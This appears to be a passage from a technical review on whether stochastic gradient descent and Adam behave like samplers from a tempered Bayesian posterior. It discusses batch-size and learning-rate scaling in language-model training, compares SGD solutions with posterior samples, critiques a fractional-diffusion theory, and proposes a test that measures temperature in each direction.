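Malladi and colleagues' theorem has the strictest requirement. The noise in the batch gradient must grow as 1/η as η goes to zero, so that it always dominates. If the gradient dominates, v is close to G², and the average and random parts of the movement both stay the same when η grows in proportion to B, as for SGD. But keeping both parts fixed while η goes to zero would again require ever stronger noise, which contradicts the assumption that the gradient dominates. Malladi and colleagues concluded that no continuous-time equation with noise exists in that case. (Their argument holds η times the standard deviation of the noise constant when it should hold η times the variance constant, but the conclusion stands.) In their image classifiers, noise dominated throughout training at small batch sizes, but only toward the end at large ones.

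Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derive equations for RMSProp and Adam that do not assume the noise dominates throughout training, but do assume the denominator stays above a positive constant. Their formula for the stationary variance also assumes that the noise is constant near the loss minimum. It is therefore reliable in flat directions with weak but steady noise, but not at a perfect fit, where the noise vanishes.

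One of their results for SignSGD does allow the noise to vanish. They assumed, as Wojtowytsch did for SGD, that the noise variance in every direction is proportional to the loss. SGD's loss can then fall to zero, but their upper bound on SignSGD's loss levels off at a value proportional to η², and simulations on quadratic losses agreed with it. The loss levels off because a weight that always moves by η can't settle. With η = 0.001 and a curvature of 1, the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum and has an average loss of at least η²/8, or about 10⁻⁷. This movement comes from the fixed step length, so it is not a sign of gradient noise or of a temperature.

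When gradients vanish, Adam's behavior is between that of SGD and SignSGD. Its steps can shrink while v, the running average of squared gradients, still includes larger past gradients. The steps grow again as v decays, unless ε, the constant added to √v in the denominator, is large enough to prevent this.

### Tests in language-model training

Recent work on language models supports the square-root rule only over part of the range of batch sizes. The clearest exception is in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, and tuned Adam's learning rate, β₁ and β₂ separately for each. Under the square-root rule, the learning rate should rise 32-fold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, but the best rate rose only about threefold. If σ was the same in both runs,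 the formula for T gives a temperature about ten times lower for the best run at batch size 1,024 than for the best run at batch size 1.

This is consistent with Malladi and colleagues' theorem, which describes how to reproduce a run rather than how to find the best one. The factor of three is also imprecise, because at a batch size of one nearly every learning rate in the search gave almost the same loss. Marek and colleagues suspect that language models train far from convergence, where a stationary distribution would matter little.

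They found that β₁ = 0.9 worked well at every batch size, whereas the square-root rule would change it. They recommend setting β₂ so that v averages over a fixed number of tokens, which means raising β₂ to the power κ when the batch grows by κ. If β₂ is close to one, this is nearly the same as multiplying 1 − β₂ by κ. Going from a batch of 512 to a batch of one changes β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999. An earlier study had kept β₂ fixed, which made small batches look worse than they were, and the new rule removed the gap. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues instead multiply 1 − β₁, 1 − β₂ and the weight decay by √κ, and report that this may work better in a language model with 160 million parameters.

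*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) calls square-root scaling a local approximation and gives two reasons why the exponent varies. The best learning rate stops growing as the batch approaches a certain size, which pushes the exponent toward zero. When the batch size changes abruptly, v reflects the old noise for a while, so Adam behaves more like SGD and the exponent moves toward one. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes a theory in which the best learning rate falls at very large batch sizes.

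Other optimizers give similarly mixed results. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) fitted an exponent of 0.62 ± 0.05 with the Scion optimizer and called it consistent with the square-root rule, although 0.5 lies outside the stated error. Dang and colleagues compared fixed, square-root and linear scaling and found that the best choice changed with the target batch size, even within one task.

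Researchers still use the rule as a practical default. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) multiplies the learning rate by √2 each time it doubles the batch size during training. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) scales both the learning rate and the weight decay by √κ, then looks for the largest batch size whose final loss is within 0.3 per cent of the best. Both papers assume the rule, so neither is strong evidence for it.

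Marek and colleagues also found that Adam's rescaling matters less when batches are small. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, plain SGD with a batch size of one and no momentum matched a standard AdamW setup with a batch size of 512, though they had not tuned the AdamW learning rate for that comparison. On a model with 124 million parameters, where they tuned both, SGD did slightly worse. In these runs, making the temperatures of different weights more equal does not seem essential for a low loss.

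## Comparing where SGD ends with a tempered posterior

A direct way to check whether SGD samples from a posterior is to train many networks with it and compare them with posterior samples. A low loss is weaker evidence, because two training methods can reach the same loss at very different weights. Researchers have compared both the networks' predictions and the regions of parameter space where they end up.

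### Comparing predictions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from random initial weights. They stopped each copy after the first pass in which it classified the whole training set correctly. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned from 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. They recorded how each copy labelled 100 test images. They treated each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible labellings as a separate function and estimated its probability under SGD as the share of copies that produced it.

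For the posterior, they used a Gaussian process, which describes the predictions of an infinitely wide network with random weights. With squared error, they could draw a million samples from its posterior, turn them into labels and count how often each function appeared. With cross-entropy, they had to approximate the probability of each function that training had found.

With squared error, the probabilities of a common function under SGD and under the posterior usually agreed within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average probability of a function is about 10⁻³⁰. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7 per cent of SGD's probability and 99.96 per cent of the posterior's. Results were similar for Adam and several other optimizers, for convolutional networks trained on images of clothing, and for a recurrent network trained on film reviews.

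The agreement was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 per cent of the training labels. Functions found in both samples accounted for 99.3 per cent of the posterior's probability but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks'. The trained networks' average test error was 13.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for the posterior.

Even the close agreement does not establish a temperature over the weights, because the posterior used in the cross-entropy experiments is the same at every temperature. It assigns a function a likelihood of one if the function fits the training set and zero otherwise. Tempering raises the likelihood to the power β, which leaves both values unchanged.

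Comparing functions also doesn't show how the weights are spread. Suppose a classifier's labels depend only on the sign of a weight w. If SGD always ends at exactly 1 or −1, with equal probability, its distribution over functions matches that of any posterior over w that is symmetric about zero, however wide.

Much of the agreement may not depend on gradient noise. Mingard and colleagues also sampled functions using a theory of infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent with tiny steps, where the only randomness is in the initial weights. These functions accounted for 65.8 per cent of SGD's probability. They suggest that a function that occupies a large volume of parameter space also tends to be reached from many starting points. This explanation does not require a stationary distribution, so it suits networks that stop training at their first perfect fit.

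### Diffusion through a porous landscape

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, proposed a theory of the weights themselves, starting from how far they move. In ordinary diffusion, the typical squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to time. In *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020), Chen, Qu and Gong found that weights spread faster than this early in training and more slowly later, when the squared distance grew as time to the power 0.78.

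Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare late training to water seeping through porous ground. The pores are regions of low loss, and dead ends and narrow passages slow the spread. They replace the time derivative in the Fokker–Planck equation with a fractional derivative, a weighted sum of past rates of change. The density then spreads more slowly but settles in the same place, because both derivatives are zero once it stops changing.

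The temperature comes from three exponents:

- The walk dimension d_w describes distance, which grows as t^(1/d_w). It is 2 for ordinary diffusion and larger for slower diffusion.
- The spectral dimension d_s describes how much of the space SGD explores. The volume it has visited by time t grows as t^(d_s/2). For ordinary diffusion in d dimensions, d_s = d.
- The LLC, λ, plays the part of the fractal dimension of the low-loss region.

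A relation from the physics of porous materials then gives d_w = 2λ/d_s. A diffusion coefficient is a squared distance divided by the time needed to cover it, and covering a distance ξ takes a time proportional to ξ^(d_w). Therefore

D_ξ = ξ²/ξ^(d_w) = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

The measurement scale ξ is the distance over which the theory averages the landscape. It should be long enough to smooth out small irregularities but short enough not to mix regions with different geometry.

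Where λ is roughly constant, D_ξ is too. If SGD reaches a stationary density there, the theory gives exp(−L/D_ξ), with the learning rate set to one. Apart from the prior, this is a tempered posterior with T = D_ξ and β = 1/(nD_ξ), so each region has its own temperature, which depends on its LLC. In the abstract of the conference version, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) limit this claim to plain SGD and to a local steady state "(if it exists)".

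### Problems with the formula

The effect of λ on the temperature depends on the units of distance. The table shows D_ξ for two regions with d_s = 2.

| λ | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 |

The more degenerate region, with λ = 3, is colder at ξ = 0.5 and hotter at ξ = 2. λ has no effect at ξ = 1. Diffusion is faster where λ is small only if ξ is above 1. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe it as faster there, but their experiment uses ξ = 0.5.

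The formula depends on units because it leaves out a constant. If distance grows as A·t^(1/d_w), the coefficient should be A^(d_w) ξ^(2 − d_w). For ordinary diffusion, where d_w = 2, the formula without A gives D_ξ = 1 regardless of the learning rate, batch size and noise. It therefore does not recover T = ησ²/(2B) in the one case where that result is certain.

Using λ as a dimension is also doubtful. Larsson interprets λ as half the codimension, where the codimension is the number of directions leading away from the set of minima. Suppose the noise is isotropic and the minima form a smooth valley in three dimensions, with one direction across it and two along it. Movement along the valley is ordinary diffusion, so the walk dimension d_w and d_s are both 2. But λ is 1/2, so 2λ/d_s gives a walk dimension of 1/2 instead of 2.

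The most important step for SGD is replacing its noise matrix with a single number. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the matrix is the Hessian times η/B. They prove that, for a small enough learning rate or a large enough batch, the matrix comes within any chosen distance of a multiple of the identity. The result holds only because the whole matrix shrinks to zero, so a matrix of zeros would also satisfy the theorem.

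In the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and η/B = 0.001, the two noise strengths are 0.001 and 0.00001. The best single value, 0.000505, differs from each by 0.000495. A learning rate ten times lower makes this error ten times smaller, but the noise in one direction is still 100 times as strong as in the other. In a null direction the noise is zero, so any positive temperature is too high.

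They also prove that SGD takes longer to leave a region with a smaller λ, assuming isotropic noise along the degenerate directions, where minibatch noise tends to be weakest. They expect similar results if the noise is slightly uneven, but that doesn't cover noise that differs a hundredfold between directions.

Their equation also omits SGD's attraction to regions of low gradient noise. Its diffusion term is ∇·(D∇p), whereas isotropic SGD noise of strength D(w) gives ∇²(Dp). The first form leaves out the factor 1/D in the stationary density, so it cannot produce the collapse that occurs for f = w²x with noisy labels.

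### Fits to language and vision models

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the diffusion picture on six pretrained networks. They trained three small language models for another 1,000 steps on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories, with a batch size of 16. They gave three image classifiers a new output layer, trained it with Adam while the other weights were frozen, and then switched to SGD for 2,000 steps. The learning rate was 0.00001 for the language models and for the classifiers' SGD steps. The last column of the table is the exponent with which distance grows over time (0.5 for ordinary diffusion).

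| Model | λ | d_s | d_s/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32.0 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 | 72.1 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.0004 |

A power law relating distance to time explained 98 per cent of the variation for the language models and nearly all of it for the image classifiers. The 33-million-parameter model's movement is close to ordinary diffusion. At the other extreme, an exponent of 0.004 means that distance grows by only 3 per cent while time grows 2,000-fold. The tiny learning rate could easily explain this, whatever the shape of the loss.

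The fits also cannot test the role of λ, because d_s comes from the same movement that it is supposed to explain. Hennick and De Baerdemacker fit a straight line to log distance against log time, call its slope d_s/(2λ), and solve for d_s. If the slope is b, then d_s = 2λb, and the temperature formula becomes

D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 1/b).

λ has cancelled. It can affect the temperature only if d_s comes from somewhere else, such as another region or an average over several runs. The theory also predicts that d_s cannot exceed λ, but with this method the prediction merely says that b is at most 0.5. When they trained TinyStories-1M with Adam, b was 0.57. They acknowledge that the theory is less consistent for Adam and does not yet cover adaptive optimizers.

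The fitted d_s varies greatly even between networks that differ only in their initial weights. In 50 such digit classifiers, λ ranged from 18.4 to 23.8, but d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. At ξ = 0.5, the positive values of d_s imply a D_ξ between about 2 and about 10²⁷⁰. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute the negative values to early training, when steep slopes drive the weights and LLC estimates can be negative. They say excluding these estimates would be reasonable, but they kept them for transparency.

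The values of λ are also uncertain. Each estimate used a single chain of 400 samples and discarded none of the initial ones. The sampling also included the kind of pull toward the starting point that Cai warns about.

Slow diffusion does not require a porous landscape either. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* uses a quadratic loss to explain the power-law movement of its image classifiers in terms of the Hessian, momentum and the structure of the noise.

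A simple calculation shows how a quadratic loss can produce the same slow growth. If C = H, the squared distance travelled at equilibrium is

τ Σᵢ (1 − e^(−hᵢt)).

In this example, where every minimum is regular, a direction with curvature hᵢ diffuses freely until time 1/hᵢ and then stops adding to the total, so steeper directions stop sooner. If the number of directions with curvature above h grows as h^(−0.78) as h falls, the total grows as t^0.78, the exponent that Chen, Qu and Gong observed.

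### The two-moons experiment

The most direct test in *Almost Bayesian* compares SGD with an approximate posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 copies of a small network on the two-moons dataset, where the task was to separate two interleaved crescents totaling 512 points. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and each run lasted 200 passes through the data with η = 0.01 and B = 128. They discarded runs that had not converged.

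To sample the posterior, they ran SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ, drawing 1,000 samples per chain. They then grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the shares of SGD solutions and posterior samples in each cluster.

SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After SGD's distribution was corrected for its predicted temperature, with ξ = 0.5, the KL divergence between it and the posterior was 0.009. This is a close match. If two clusters had equal posterior shares, the same divergence would correspond to corrected SGD shares of about 57 and 43 per cent.

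However, they chose ξ by trying different values and checking how well the theory's distribution matched the observed SGD distribution. The result shows that some value of ξ works for this dataset, but it does not test a temperature predicted in advance. One adjustable number can also produce a match more easily when there are fewer clusters. Agreement across clusters is weak evidence about the spread within them, where null directions would matter most.

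The SGLD chains also started from points that SGD supplied, so if chains rarely cross between clusters, each cluster's share mainly reflects how many chains began there. Under the SGLD rule given earlier, 10,000 steps at the reported learning rate of 0.00001 amount to 0.1 units of time. In that time, a chain becomes nearly independent of its starting position only in directions with curvature above about 10. Some implementations multiply the gradient by n/2, which would raise the total time to about 26 units and lower this threshold to about 0.04.

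SGD may not have settled either. Its 800 steps amount to 8 units of time, after which it is still at 92 per cent of its initial distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature 0.01. Hennick and De Baerdemacker list the assumption of an approximate steady state as a limitation. They also note that label noise could keep probability circulating, and they leave open how long SGD takes to equilibrate.

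They say their result explains the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found. But training in those experiments usually stopped at the first perfect fit, before it could reach a steady state. The simpler explanation is that some solutions attract SGD from many starting points.

### Other recent comparisons

Most other recent work uses the posterior as a model of training without testing whether SGD samples from it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes singular learning theory as exact for Bayesian learning, "not directly for stochastic gradient descent". *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses the LLC to predict which region the posterior concentrates in, but treats when SGD moves there as a separate question. Its experiments track λ during training but do not compare SGD's distribution with the posterior.

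Physicists' theories of trained networks often avoid the problem by changing the algorithm. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) assumes training with independent Gaussian noise, and notes that minibatch noise is more structured. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) also uses Langevin training, and warns that the order in which training time goes to infinity and noise goes to zero matters. Taking infinite training time first gives the zero-temperature limit of the posterior, while removing the noise first can leave the network wherever gradient descent stops. SGD with very weak noise may therefore look like the second case for any practical length of training.

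For large models, the posterior is hard to sample at low temperatures. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* sampled one network component at several temperatures. At T = 0.00001 and below, the chains failed standard checks for convergence and for enough independent samples. In the example with two curvatures, SGD's temperature in the flat direction is 0.000005, which is in this range. A decisive comparison therefore needs a small network.

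Corlouer and Macé's toy potentials are small enough but too simple, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues' free-energy fits cannot separate one temperature from several.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would measure temperature separately in each direction, without assuming a quadratic minimum. Let xᵢ be the position along direction i, measured from any fixed point. If the density is exp(−L/T) and negligible at the edges of the region, integration by parts gives

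average of xᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢ = T

for every i. This holds for a quartic valley as well as a quadratic one, and requires neither λ nor ξ. For SGD with small steps, the same average is η/(2B) times the average noise variance along that direction. In the example with two curvatures, it would be 0.0005 along the steep axis and 0.000005 along the flat one.

When the noise varies with position, a second measurement is needed. Under exp(−L/T), the average of xᵢ³ ∂L/∂xᵢ, divided by three times the average of xᵢ², also equals T, but it gives more weight to distant points. For the earlier one-weight model with noise variance 1 + 2x², curvature 1 and τ = 0.1, the two measurements give 0.056 and 0.071, whereas they would be equal if the weight followed exp(−L/T).

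Null directions need a weak penalty on the weights to have a stationary distribution. With a penalty of ½ρ|w|² and ρ = 0.01, a tempered posterior at temperature 0.0005 has a standard deviation of 0.22 along such a direction. If SGD receives no noise there, its distance from zero shrinks by a factor of e every 1,000 steps at η = 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the two outcomes would be easy to tell apart.

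The experiment would use a small network with smooth activations, some irreducible loss and several regions with different λ. It would compare three algorithms:

- ordinary SGD, with batches drawn with replacement so that errors do not cancel within a pass;
- Langevin dynamics at a known temperature, to check that the measurements recover it;
- SGD with extra noise that fills in the weak directions until the total is equal everywhere.

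Half the runs in each region would start from SGD solutions and half from posterior samples. Measurements would count only after the two halves became indistinguishable. If they never did, either the runs would be too short to decide the question or the region would contain separate parts that SGD cannot move between.

If SGD has a local temperature, readings will be equal in all directions within a region, though they may differ between regions. To test the theory in *Almost Bayesian* further, researchers would fix ξ and d_s using one region and one setting of η and B, then predict the temperature elsewhere from λ. If readings within a region differ by a factor that does not shrink as η falls, SGD has no temperature there. If the extra noise then makes the readings equal, uneven minibatch noise is the cause.

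Detecting circulation would need a separate measurement, such as counting how often runs cross between two places in each direction. Circulation alone would rule out thermal equilibrium but not a match with the posterior, because runs can circulate while their density stays exactly exp(−L/T).

Kühn and Rosenow's experiment on a small image classifier comes closest to this design. They found nearly constant variance over much of the curvature range, which implies that temperature is proportional to curvature within a single region. They did not compare the network with a posterior or look at null directions, and the network was still drifting, but the result is evidence against assigning a single temperature even to that region.
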